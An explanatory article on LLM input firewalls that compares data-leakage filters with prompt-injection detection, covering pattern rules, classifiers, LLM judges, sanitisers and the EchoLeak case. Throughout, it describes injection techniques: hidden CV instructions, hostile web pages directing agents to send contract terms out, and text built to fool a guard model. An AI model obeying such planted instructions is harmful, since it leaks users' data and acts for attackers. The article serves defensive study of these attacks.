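# Extending LLM Input Firewalls from Data Leakage to Prompt Injection

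## What are LLM input firewalls and prompt injection?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in response. People use one through a chat page or through other software that sends it text on their behalf. An LLM input firewall is software that inspects text on its way to the model, then allows it, redacts parts of it, warns the user or blocks it. The name comes from network security. FINOS's *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, a guidance page from a foundation for open-source software in finance, compares the idea with a web application firewall, which checks incoming requests to a website for known attack patterns and filters what the site sends back.

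Organisations may want an LLM input firewall to guard against data leakage and prompt injection. Employees paste customer records, passwords and source code into chats, which sends the text outside the company. Detecting such material before it leaves is called data leakage prevention (DLP). Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. A firewall built to prevent leakage already scans the text sent to the model, so it seems well placed to detect injections too, and some designers plan to add this.

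*Multi-Agent Firewall Architecture for Privacy Protection of Sensitive Data* (García Cuesta, Mateo Torrejón and Sánchez-Macián, 2026) proposes an open-source firewall that combines a browser extension with a proxy, a program that relays network traffic and can read it. Behind these two components, a chain of detectors looks for sensitive data and proprietary code. The paper lists handling prompt injection as a future addition.

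### One prompt, from the browser and back

Suppose an insurance claims handler pastes a customer's letter into a chat page and asks for a polite reply. The letter contains a name, a phone number and a bank account number.

The earliest place to check a prompt is the web page where the user types it, before anything leaves the computer. The prototype in *Casper* (2024) does this with a Chrome extension of only about a thousand lines of code. The extension becomes active when the user visits the ChatGPT website and runs all three of its filter layers inside the browser. Users can tell it which personal details, patterns and sensitive topics to look for. But a script that calls a model through its programming interface (API) never opens a web page, so a browser extension can't inspect what the script sends.

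A proxy can cover that gap. The García Cuesta design's proxy handles both HTTP(S), in which the browser sends a request and the server answers, and WebSocket, which keeps a connection open so that either end can send messages at any time. Chat services can use either, so a proxy that handled only one would miss some prompts. García Cuesta and colleagues describe the extension and proxy together as total traffic interception, but that can only hold for machines and networks that the organisation controls. For example, the same claims handler could photograph the letter with a private phone.

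The García Cuesta design uses two kinds of detectors at this checkpoint. Deterministic detectors apply fixed rules and give the same answer every time. They usually use regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of a given form, such as an email address or a run of sixteen digits. Patterns alone raise many false alarms, because order numbers and tracking codes are also runs of digits. *SurrogateShield* (2026), a proxy that runs on the user's side, therefore adds validity checks. A random nine-digit sequence passes one of these checks only about 10% of the time, which cuts the false alarms roughly tenfold. A later stage gives each finding a confidence score, accepts findings that score 0.85 or above, and sends those that score at least 0.60 but below 0.85 to another detector.

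The other kind is semantic analysis by an LLM, which looks for material without a fixed form. A paragraph about an unannounced merger may contain nothing that a rule could match, but a model asked to judge whether it is confidential might catch it. Mixing methods is common. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes production pipelines that combine pattern rules, models that recognise named entities such as people and places, and trained classifiers, and that increasingly use LLMs to judge free text.

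The mixture takes time and computing power. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), a comparison of four redaction designs on synthetic text, notes that machine-learning tools such as Microsoft's Presidio can find names that no rule anticipated, but need more processor time and take seconds to load. The comparison also measures how many ordinary business terms survive, because a redactor that strips out half of the letter protects the customer but leaves too little text for a useful reply. The layered architecture from García Cuesta and colleagues lets the organisation deploying it balance computing power, depth of detection and delay.

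If the firewall finds the name and the account number, it could block the prompt, or remove those details and send the rest. *SurrogateShield* instead replaces all personal data with invented substitutes before it calls the model. It then keeps two records of the conversation. The model receives only the record with the substitutes, while the claims handler reads a version with the real name restored.

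All this has to happen early because the prompt is later copied to several places. It goes to the model's provider and into application logs. *Redacting Personal Data* points out that in many well-run set-ups it also goes into an observability platform, where engineers keep prompts and responses for debugging.

Whoever runs the service at the other end may have a second firewall. Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects web traffic, announced one that sits in front of an application's model and scans every API request for patterns and signatures of possible attacks. The two products have little in common beyond the name and their position next to the model. The insurer's firewall guards against what its own staff send out, while Cloudflare's protects a service from what strangers send in.

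An application then usually puts its own standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words. It may also search a collection of documents and add any text that looks relevant, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search uses embeddings, which are numerical representations of the text. FINOS recommends filtering internal documents before sending them to an outside service that converts them into embeddings, because ordinary security tools can hardly inspect the text after conversion.

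If the model is part of an agent, a system that can call tools and act on the results, a firewall can also inspect the files, web addresses and tables the agent handles. *Who Guards the Guard?* tests firewalls at this boundary, where, according to its abstract, "data may be mistaken for instructions". A browser extension does not read this material when the provider's server fetches it.

Finally, a firewall can check the reply for private data leaked from the retrieved documents, or for an unexpected format that may indicate manipulation. A thorough check needs the whole answer, but most chat services stream it word by word. Waiting for the whole answer loses the speed of streaming, while a filter that runs during streaming can cancel a bad answer only after the user has read some of it. FINOS treats that brief exposure as a risk to weigh against the sensitivity of the data. Another FINOS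 page, *AI Firewall Implementation and Management*, uses "AI firewall" for a control over prompts, content and responses, so an input firewall is one part of an AI firewall.

### Injection and jailbreaks

The system prompt, user request and retrieved documents all reach the model as one continuous text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the root problem is that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data.

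In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a shop might instruct its chatbot to discuss only orders, and a customer might tell it to ignore that rule and write a limerick about cheese. The injection succeeds if the chatbot writes the limerick.

In indirect injection, the attacker plants an instruction in something the model will read, and needs no access to the system. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Here the user is the victim, and a check on what the recruiter typed would find nothing suspicious.

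A jailbreak is a user's attempt to bypass the model's own rules about what it may produce. For example, a user might ask a chatbot that avoids swearing to play a foul-mouthed pirate, hoping the role will make it swear. The cheese limerick was not a jailbreak because it broke only the shop's rule, not one set by the company that trained the model.

People in the field disagree about what counts as prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a non-profit organisation's widely used list of security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Its definition of direct injection also includes users who trigger unexpected behaviour by accident, which is much broader than the usual meaning of "attack". According to SC Media, a trade publication, OWASP tied injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and by 2025 distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect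 injection.

Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, wants it kept separate from jailbreaking. He objected in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that an earlier NIST report had misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts both under a broader heading, "direct prompting attacks", which is closer to his view.

This disagreement matters in practice because a detector trained on jailbreaks has learned mostly from examples of users asking for forbidden output, and it may miss the line in the CV, which asks for nothing forbidden. A reported detection rate for "injections" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the test included jailbreaks, instructions like the one in the CV, or both.

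The terminology in the García Cuesta abstract is also confusing. It names "prompt injection evasion" as an example of a future security enhancement. In security research, "evasion" normally means that an attacker gets past a detector by changing the text so that the detector passes it but the model still acts on it. That would hardly be an enhancement to a privacy firewall, so the phrase appears to mean a component that helps the user avoid injections.

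They describe the components that would carry such additions as extensible. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), an open-source guardrail system designed from the start to secure agents, also lets developers add their own scanners if they can write a regular expression or a prompt. Adding a new detector to a firewall is easy enough, but the detector may not recognise injections. An injection need not contain anything confidential for a leakage filter to find, so an injection detector has to look for other signs.

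### What the scores measure

García Cuesta and colleagues report F1 scores of up to 94.93% with optimal configurations. These scores apply only to the leakage task because injection handling is still a future component. A hypothetical test of an injection detector on 1,000 texts, 100 of them real attacks, can illustrate what F1 measures.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
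| Harmless texts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are real attacks, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. When harmless texts far outnumber attacks, a detector can have a low FPR but only middling precision.

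F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 71%

F1 is calculated the same way for leakage, with confidential items in place of attacks. An F1 of 94.93% is a good score, but very different firewalls can earn it. One might never raise a false alarm but miss almost one confidential item in ten (precision 100%, recall about 90.3%), while another might miss nothing but be wrong in almost one flag out of ten. A bank's security officer would probably prefer the second, but the employees who have to click through its warnings might not. The formula leaves out the 855 harmless texts that passed, so nobody can work out an FPR from an F1 alone. The abstract gives the figure without the test data or the split between precision and recall. It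 also gives the score as "up to" 94.93%, so an organisation that picks a cheaper or faster configuration may not get the best score.

All four of these measures describe the detector, whereas the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reached the goal. In the invented test, the detector missed 20 of the 100 attacks. If the firewall blocks everything the detector flags, and the model acts on 12 of the 20 missed attacks, the ASR is 12%. A system can therefore have a low ASR even when its detector has poor recall, provided that the model or a later safeguard resists the attacks that get through.

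*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) reports the attack success rate (ASR) when outside agents try to draw private information out of a user's assistant. Without a firewall, ASR was 88.51%. A component that limits the data available to the assistant reduced it to 29.33%, one that strips persuasive framing from incoming messages reduced it to 20.67%, and the two together reduced it to 7.77%. Neither component needs to label a message as malicious to reduce ASR, so the reduction cannot be read as a detector's recall.

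Studies also differ in the unit they count. The development test in *Who Guards the Guard?* has 19 adversarial and 4 harmless cases. Each of the 23 cases is run twice under every combination of four firewall conditions and six guard models, for a total of 1,104 executions. The attack success rate per execution can differ widely from the rate per case, which counts a case as lost if the attack ever worked, even when both are calculated from the same records.

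## Why does a filter built for data leakage miss prompt injection?

A leakage filter might flag the phone number in the job candidate's CV, but it would let the hidden instruction through because the instruction contains nothing secret.

Adding rules about instructions to a data leakage filter helps less than one might hope, because the two tasks differ in what the filter must find, who is trying to hide it, which way it travels, how much depends on the sender, and whether the detector is itself a target. None of these differences is absolute, and some leaks are nearly as hard to catch as injections.

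### A checksum for cards, but not for instructions

A payment card number has the same form wherever it appears. Microsoft's *Credit card number*, a reference page for the company's DLP rules, describes it as 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn test, a calculation that catches typing mistakes. Starting with the second digit from the right, the test doubles every other digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the unchanged digits, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

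Here is the calculation for the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111:

| Digits | Treatment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 at the start | Doubled | 8 |
| Seven of the 1s | Doubled | 14 |
| The other eight 1s | Unchanged | 8 |
| Total | | 30 |

The total is a multiple of 10, so the number passes. If someone types 2 instead of 1 at the end, the total becomes 31 and the number fails.

A mistake in any other single digit would also make it fail. An error in a digit that isn't doubled changes the total by 1 to 9, so the total is no longer a multiple of 10. Doubling (and subtracting 9 where needed) turns the ten digits into ten different values from 0 to 9, so an error in a doubled digit also changes the total by 1 to 9.

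Only one of the ten possible final digits makes the checksum valid, so one random string in ten still passes. Microsoft's rule therefore also checks the surrounding text, and assigns high confidence if there is an expiry date or a keyword within 300 characters. The keywords include "security code", the names of card brands, and equivalents in languages from German to Japanese. If the filter finds only the digits and a valid checksum, it assigns low confidence.

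The rule also ignores numbers reserved for testing. It should therefore let 4111 1111 1111 1111 through, since Microsoft's *Sensitive information type REGEX validators and additional check* gives that number as an example of a test card to exclude.

No calculation like the card-number checksum can show that an instruction is an attack. Keywords are a poor substitute. The card rule uses them only to add confidence to a finding already based on the digits, whereas an injection rule would have no other evidence. David C warns against lists of known bad phrases because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

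In *ControlNet*, Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025) present a firewall for systems that use RAG. They likewise consider regular expressions ineffective against malicious queries and poisoned documents, because both are free text. Their firewall instead looks for unusual patterns of activity inside the model.

But plenty of confidential material has no checksum either. In *LeakSealer*, Panebianco, Trovò and colleagues (2025) studied how to detect personal data leaking into a model's answers. They point out that a simple filter could remove all the sensitive details if they had a complete list. In practice they have only examples from past conversations, and they say sensitive information is hard to define formally.

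Their system therefore groups similar past conversations, asks a person to label representative ones as safe or malicious, and trains a classifier on the result. On their own dataset of leaks, it scored 0.97 on a measure that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. The next best system, Llama Guard, scored 0.84.

So the contrast is sharpest for card numbers and much weaker for something like a paragraph about an unannounced merger. Even then, the company can compare outgoing prompts with its merger documents, whereas it has no copy of an injection that someone will write next week.

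### Careless users and people who hide

Most people whose prompts pass through a leakage filter are probably not trying to defeat it. *Guarding Your Conversations* (Uzor, Al-Qudah et al., 2025) argues that the interactive nature of chat has led people to share private information in unprecedented ways. No attacker is involved when the insurance claims handler asks for a polite reply to a customer, and the handler has no reason to disguise the customer's account number. If the firewall blocks the prompt, the handler will probably delete the number and try again.

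Someone who plants an injection wants it to get past the firewall. If the firewall blocks it, the attacker can reword the instruction and try again, for as long as the attempts take little effort.

The Luhn test, for example, is designed to catch typing errors. It offers no protection against deceit, because anyone can work out a valid final digit. The test is still adequate for a filter that has to find real card numbers people have pasted in without thinking.

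The difference also affects how far a test score can be trusted. Suppose a leakage filter catches 95% of the account numbers in last month's prompts. It will probably do about as well next month, because the staff have no reason to start writing account numbers differently. Catching 95% of last month's attacks is much weaker evidence that an injection detector will catch next month's, because the next attacker may know what it catches and write something different.

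This is a difference of degree, though, because a leakage filter can also face a determined adversary. An employee who wants to take a customer list to a competitor can disguise it so that it no longer matches the filter's patterns.

Yao and colleagues also include malicious data theft among the threats to their system. They describe two adversaries, both of whom try to hide. The one seeking data is a client with ordinary access who behaves like a legitimate user. This client tries to learn the system prompt and other details of the set-up, then uses them to write better queries for extracting documents. The other adversary, who isn't after data, supplies documents to the database and can plant false information or text that diverts the conversation.

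A leakage filter that is easy to fool can still be useful because it prevents many honest mistakes. An injection detector that is easy to fool is much less useful, since hardly anyone writes an injection by mistake.

### Text that never reaches the proxy

A company's leakage firewall is well placed to catch confidential text, which has to pass through the browser or the proxy on its way from an employee's computer to the model's provider. An indirect injection usually starts elsewhere, such as in a web page, a shared file or the result of a tool call, and may reach the model without passing through the employee's computer.

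The order of events in a RAG system, as Yao and colleagues describe it, shows why. A user sends a query, *q*, and the server retrieves relevant documents, *D*. It then gives the model, *f*, the query and the documents together with the system prompt, *p*:

answer = *f*(*q*, *p*, *D*)

A proxy on the user's side receives the outgoing query *q* and the returning answer, but not the documents *D*. Even a better detector in the proxy would miss an injection in one of those documents, because the text never passes through the proxy. The same is true when a chat service searches the web from its provider's own servers.

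The size of this gap depends on which computer fetches the content. A file that an employee uploads goes through the proxy. If a program on the company's own machines retrieves documents and sends them to a model's API, the documents are part of the request and the firewall can read them. A company that runs its own assistants this way can inspect far more than one whose staff use a public chat page.

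When an agent operates the user's browser, a filter on the user's device can also examine some of the hostile text. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) is a defence for such agents, and its Sentinel component runs on the device. The Sentinel can examine a web page's text and structure, but it doesn't analyse the page as an image, so it may miss an instruction that appears only in a picture. In the paper's experiments, the checks on the device blocked 13.1% of the samples and saved the same share of calls to the cloud. The remaining 86.9% still needed a component elsewhere.

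Outgoing and incoming messages need different treatment, even when they all pass through one point. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* describes every message between a user's assistant and an outside agent as crossing a trust boundary. Outgoing messages can expose the user's personal data, and incoming ones expose the assistant to the outside agent's unrestricted language, so the design uses a separate firewall for each direction. A leakage filter applied unchanged to incoming messages would search them for secrets, which an attacker's instructions don't need to contain.

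### Who wrote the sentence

Suppose an assistant manages a user's email and calendar, and a message arrives that says "the meeting has moved, update the calendar". The assistant should probably do what it asks if the meeting's organiser wrote it, but the same words from a stranger are a prompt injection and may cause the user to miss the meeting.

A detector that receives only the words has to give both messages the same label, so it either raises a false alarm about the organiser or misses the stranger. A larger model or more training examples can't fix this. The detector also needs the message's provenance, a record of who or what the text came from.

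Whether the assistant should act on a message depends on what the user asked for as well as who sent it. If the user wanted only a summary of the morning's email, the assistant should mention the organiser's message without changing the calendar. If the user asked it to arrange a meeting with a new client, a message from an unfamiliar address may be the one the user is waiting for.

Privacy depends on context too. *1-2-3 Check*, by Li, Sun and colleagues, builds on contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. A patient's diagnosis may properly go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, though the words are the same. The paper divides the judgement among several LLM agents and reports a 36% reduction in leaks of private information on a benchmark. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a firewall refuses to tell a hospital doctor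 about the hospital's revenue because the doctor's role covers only patient information.

A company that screens its employees' prompts usually has an easier version of this problem. Every prompt goes to the same outside provider, so the company can decide once that card numbers must not go there. An assistant's inbox has no single party like this, because each message may come from a different person, and one prompt to the model may contain text from several of them.

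Software engineers have solved a similar problem for databases. A website might ask a visitor for a surname and insert the reply into a command written in SQL, a language for querying databases. In an attack called SQL injection, the visitor types a piece of SQL instead, and the database may run it and reveal or change other people's records.

The standard defence is a parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, even if it looks like a command. Nobody needs to detect malicious surnames, because the database can already reliably distinguish the programmer's command from the visitor's data.

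David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection because the comparison encourages developers to expect an equally clean fix. A prompt has no separate place for data. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to prioritize certain instructions, but in his view this only adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. He thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

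He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy" instead. This older term describes a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The calendar assistant fits the description well, since it is allowed to change the calendar and the stranger isn't. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

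David C's claim about the future is a judgement, and it might not hold for a different kind of model. The history of SQL injection is another reason for caution, because a good fix doesn't help people who don't use it. He describes SQL injection as now rare on websites, which may be a little optimistic, since in 2025 it still ranked second on the MITRE Corporation's list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

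### A guard that can be injected

A regular expression only compares characters with a pattern, so an instruction to ignore the pattern has no effect on it. An LLM can follow such an instruction, and some leakage firewalls, including the one from García Cuesta and colleagues, use an LLM to evaluate text.

To use an LLM as a judge, the firewall has to put the suspect text into a prompt with the judge's instructions, which is the same arrangement that makes the main model vulnerable. A hostile document could contain one instruction for the main model and another telling the judge that the document is harmless.

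Ordinary leakage rarely exposes this weakness, because data such as a bank account number isn't written to persuade, and the claims handler has no reason to argue with the filter. Once the same judge has to look for injections, nearly every text it should catch is an attempt to influence an LLM.

A fixed rule at the end of the process can still fail to stop prompt injection if a prompt can influence the component that chooses which rule applies. *The Cognitive Firewall* enforces its final limits deterministically, but those limits depend on how a planning component has interpreted the purpose of the task. The paper concedes that a sufficiently persuasive prompt can shift the task into a permissive mode, and the firewall then enforces the rule as written but with the wrong setting. The paper suggests asking the user for permission as a next step, which would also help with false alarms.

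If the judge can only return a label, it has no tools to misuse, so the worst an attacker can cause at that stage is a wrong label. The attacker's text must also both deceive the judge and work on the main model, which may be harder than deceiving one model, though perhaps not by much if the two are similar. A developer can also use a classifier that only produces a score and doesn't follow instructions, but an attacker may still find wording that gets a low score.

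Panebianco and colleagues note that checking each message with an LLM doubles a provider's model calls. A company might accept that cost for the few leakage cases that pattern matching can't resolve. Checking every web page and email an agent reads would cost much more, and the LLM doing the checking would still be open to attack.

### When an injection causes a leak

An injection can cause a leak, which makes it hard to treat the two as separate problems with a separate product for each. Panebianco and colleagues describe confidentiality as the main thing at risk from injection in RAG systems, because an attacker can manipulate the system into disclosing sensitive information from retrieved documents.

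An employee might ask an assistant with access to company files to summarise a supplier's web page, and that page might contain an instruction to find a contract and send its terms to an outside address. The leakage filter rightly passes the employee's request because it contains nothing confidential. If the assistant follows the instruction on the page, it sends the contract terms out through a tool call or a link that the filter never inspects, and the company loses the kind of information it bought the firewall to protect.

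In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on an organisation's emails and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Security had found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. *Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts* (Dissent, 2025) reports that a well-phrased email would have been enough to make Copilot leak sensitive data, without a click from the victim. A filter that checks only what employees type would not have inspected that email.

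GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record, shows that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both rated the threat to confidentiality as high and recorded that an attacker needed no privileges or action from the user. They disagreed about whether the harm could spread beyond the vulnerable component and whether an attacker could also alter data.

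Microsoft fixed the flaw before making it public. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a post from a security vendor, dates the repair to May 2025 and says customers didn't need to do anything. These accounts report no evidence of a real attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation in the public record, but only three days after publication, so the entry can't rule out an attack that no one had noticed. EchoLeak is good evidence that an injection could open a route for confidential data to leave, but not that anyone stole data that way.

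A year later, The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) described SearchLeak, a related flaw that Varonis Threat Labs found in Copilot's enterprise search. One click on a link could have exposed emails, calendar details and indexed files. The link pointed to a genuine Microsoft domain, so tools that look for suspicious web addresses were unlikely to flag it. Microsoft rated this flaw critical too, although its numerical score was only 6.5, and has since mitigated it.

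These cases make a reasonable argument for extending a leakage firewall to outgoing tool calls, rather than only adding an injection detector for prompts. The rules that recognise a card number in a prompt would recognise it just as well in a tool call, whatever wording the attacker used to trigger the call, provided the number was still in readable form. However, the firewall would need access to those calls. The public record lists EchoLeak as a flaw in an exclusively hosted service, where the provider decides what a customer's firewall can inspect.

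## How do prompt-injection detectors decide?

Prompt injections have no checksum to verify, so many detectors examine the wording of the text. Others give the text to a model and check its behavior, or measure activity inside the model that the firewall protects. These approaches differ in how much computation and access they need, and some don't work when the protected model belongs to another company.

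### Pattern rules

The simplest detector is a list of regular expressions, and the firewall flags any incoming text that matches at least one of them. One pattern might match commands to ignore earlier instructions, and another might match text formatted like a system message. Matching takes almost no computing power, and an engineer can see exactly which pattern caused an alarm.

A rule matches wording, so it misses reworded attacks and can also raise false alarms, for example on a news article that quotes a well-known injection.

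Pattern rules may be more useful for choosing which texts to examine more closely. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a browser agent that uses 25 regular-expression cues alongside an LLM-based classifier. To build a dataset of injections, they sampled up to 3,000 web pages a day that matched a cue. Three LLMs then judged each page twice, and the researchers kept only pages judged to contain an injection in at least four of the six votes.

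Detectors can also check, with little compute, how unexpected each word is in its context, which is measured by perplexity. *UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier detector, ONION, that looks for words with high perplexity. This can catch a string of random symbols, but it fails when the attacker's text is fluent.

### Small classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following rules that someone has written. ProtectAI's detector, which builds on a language model called DeBERTa, and Meta's Prompt Guard are both text classifiers. They work roughly as follows:

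1. The software splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a number.
2. An encoder, a neural network that represents text numerically, turns the tokens into lists of numbers that reflect their context. "Ignore" in "ignore the typo on page 2" can therefore get a different representation from "ignore" in an attack.
3. A final layer reduces all this to a single number, the logit, *z*. A higher logit means a more suspicious text.
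4. A formula converts the logit to a score between 0 and 1: *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). A logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −1 gives 0.27.
5. The firewall flags the text if the score reaches a threshold.

A firewall's operator can lower the threshold to catch more attacks, but with more false alarms, or raise it to do the opposite. The effect depends on how the scores are distributed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, tested the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 with a threshold of 0.5. They note that its scores typically fall below 0.2 or above 0.8, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would probably change few decisions.

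A classifier learns whatever cue separates the attacks from the harmless texts in its training data, which may or may not be the presence of an injection. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with a very simple classifier, trained on 500 clean texts from a summarisation dataset and 500 contaminated ones. An existing encoder turned each text into a list of numbers, and a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units learned to tell the two groups apart. All the contaminated texts used the same style of attack, so the network could succeed by learning that style alone.

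The harmless training examples matter just as much. If they contain few instructions, the classifier may learn that any instruction is an attack and flag harmless text such as a recipe. PIGuard is a guardrail designed to reduce this mistake, which its developers call "overdefense".

### Training on a page and its clean twin

If a developer collects pages containing injections mostly from forums and harmless pages mostly from news sites, a classifier could score well on this collection just by recognising forums. It would then flag harmless forum pages and miss injections in news articles.

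Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by training on pairs of pages, each consisting of an attacked page and a copy without the injection. Both pages have the same topic, layout and legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. The researchers used 29,500 pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, which has one detector for text and another for screenshots. Each detector started as a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters, and the researchers gave it a final layer that produces a logit.

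Training adjusts the detector to reduce a number called the loss. For an attacked page *x*⁺ and its clean twin *x*⁻, Chen and colleagues use this loss, where *f* is the detector's logit:

loss = ½ [BCE(*f*(*x*⁺), 1) + BCE(*f*(*x*⁻), 0)] + λ × softplus(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻))

The part in square brackets is ordinary classification loss. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, which is small when the logit agrees with the correct label (1 for an attack, 0 for a clean page) and large when it confidently disagrees:

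- BCE(*z*, 1) = ln(1 + e^(−*z*))
- BCE(*z*, 0) = ln(1 + e^*z*)

The last part compares the two pages. Softplus(*u*) is ln(1 + e^*u*), which is close to zero when *u* is well below zero and grows as *u* rises. This part therefore shrinks as the attacked page's logit rises above its twin's. The margin *m* sets the target gap between the two logits, and λ sets the comparison's weight. For the text detector, *m* is 0.5 and λ is 0.75.

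Suppose a detector gives the attacked page a logit of 2 and the clean twin a logit of −1. The classification losses are ln(1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.127 and ln(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.313, which average 0.22. The comparison term is 0.75 × ln(1 + e^(0.5 − 2 − 1)) ≈ 0.06, so the total loss is 0.28. The table compares this detector with two worse ones, which are also invented.

| Detector | Logit, attacked page | Logit, clean twin | Classification loss | Comparison term | Total loss |
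|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises only forums | 3 | 3 | 1.55 | 0.73 | 2.28 |
| Ranks the pair correctly but flags both pages | 2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 1.08 |
| Separates the pages | 2 | −1 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The forum detector gives both pages the same logit because both come from the same forum. On the unpaired collection, its logit of 3 for an attacked forum page would have given a loss of only 0.05. On a pair, it assigns the wrong label to one of the two pages with high confidence. A less extreme logit would reduce the loss only a little, because any detector that gives both pages the same logit has a loss of at least 1.42. To get a lower loss, it has to use something that differs between the two pages.

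The second detector ranks the attacked page above its clean twin, but it flags both if the threshold is at a logit of 0. The comparison therefore can't replace ordinary classification. In use, the firewall receives one page without a clean twin, so it has to classify the page from its logit alone.

The classification loss alone would also penalize the forum detector if the training data contained both twins. In this example, it accounts for more than two-thirds of that detector's total loss. The comparison term adds pressure to widen the gap within each pair.

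Pairing removes every cue that the two pages share, but the injection might still add cues that have little to do with its meaning. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shares no language with the page, most often because the injection is in English and the page is not. A detector could learn to flag a sudden change of language. An LLM also rewrote private details on the pages but left the injections unchanged, so the two may differ in style, which a detector could also pick up.

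A web page is usually too long for a small detector to read at once. BrowseSafe-Guard divides it into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, calculates a logit for each and uses the highest as the page's score. An injection in the middle of a long page therefore isn't diluted by the harmless text around it. But each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless window had a 0.1% chance of setting off the detector, and windows were independent, a page with 50 harmless windows would have a nearly 5% chance of a false alarm. Chen and colleagues set the threshold using whole pages, so it accounts for this effect, and they set it separately for each format in which an agent might read a page.

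The text detector takes about 80 to 210 milliseconds per page, depending on the format, and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented graphics processor. The screenshot detector works similarly but uses a small picture of the whole page and a series of larger tiles instead of text windows.

### Asking an LLM to judge the text

A firewall can also prompt a general-purpose LLM to check whether the text contains an injection. This needs no training, and the developer can change what counts as an attack by editing the prompt. The decision depends on how the LLM interprets the developer's description of an attack, so the LLM can recognise an attack that shares no wording with earlier ones.

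Recognising an injection is a different task from resisting one, so an LLM may detect attacks that it would otherwise follow. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models both as judges and as agents working on a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same injection when they asked it separately. A second call to the same model can therefore help detect injections, though the judge can also be manipulated.

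A model used as a judge usually returns a label and perhaps an explanation. Chen and colleagues had each model they tested return 0 or 1 with a short reason, and instructed it in the prompt to prefer "safe" unless the malicious intent was clear. A label alone gives the operator no threshold to adjust, so to make the judge stricter, the operator has to reword the prompt and test it again.

Sometimes the judge returns neither label. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to assess 42% of the attacked pages in HTML, the code of a web page, and 18% of the clean ones. The firewall's designer has to decide whether to block text that the judge refuses to assess. Blocking it adds to the false alarms, but letting it through allows an attacker to avoid inspection by making the judge refuse. An LLM can also give different answers to the same text. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's output varied even at the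 setting meant to remove randomness.

The main drawback is cost. Judging 1,000 pages with the leading commercial models cost Chen and colleagues between $18.95 and $180.61, at least a hundred times as much as with BrowseSafe-Guard.

### Deleting the suspect text

Blocking the whole CV because of one hidden line would also withhold the rest, which the recruiter still needs. A sanitiser tries to remove the injection and pass on everything else.

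DataFilter, by Wang and colleagues, is a fine-tuned version of the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It receives the trusted instruction ("summarise this candidate's strengths") and the untrusted data (the CV), separated by a special marker. It then outputs the CV without the hidden line, and the main model receives this cleaned version.

DataFilter is given the user's instruction because many harmless documents contain commands. AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for agents, includes an email listing things to do that week. A filter that deleted every imperative sentence would leave the user with an empty list. DataFilter tries to remove only commands that are extraneous to the task, so it relies partly on the wording and partly on how well the text fits the user's request.

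To create training data, Wang and colleagues started with about 19,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and the data they apply to. They inserted an instruction from one example into the data of another and trained the model to return the original data. They placed the instruction at a random point in the data in 60% of cases and at the start or end in the rest. They also included untouched examples so that the model would learn to leave clean text alone.

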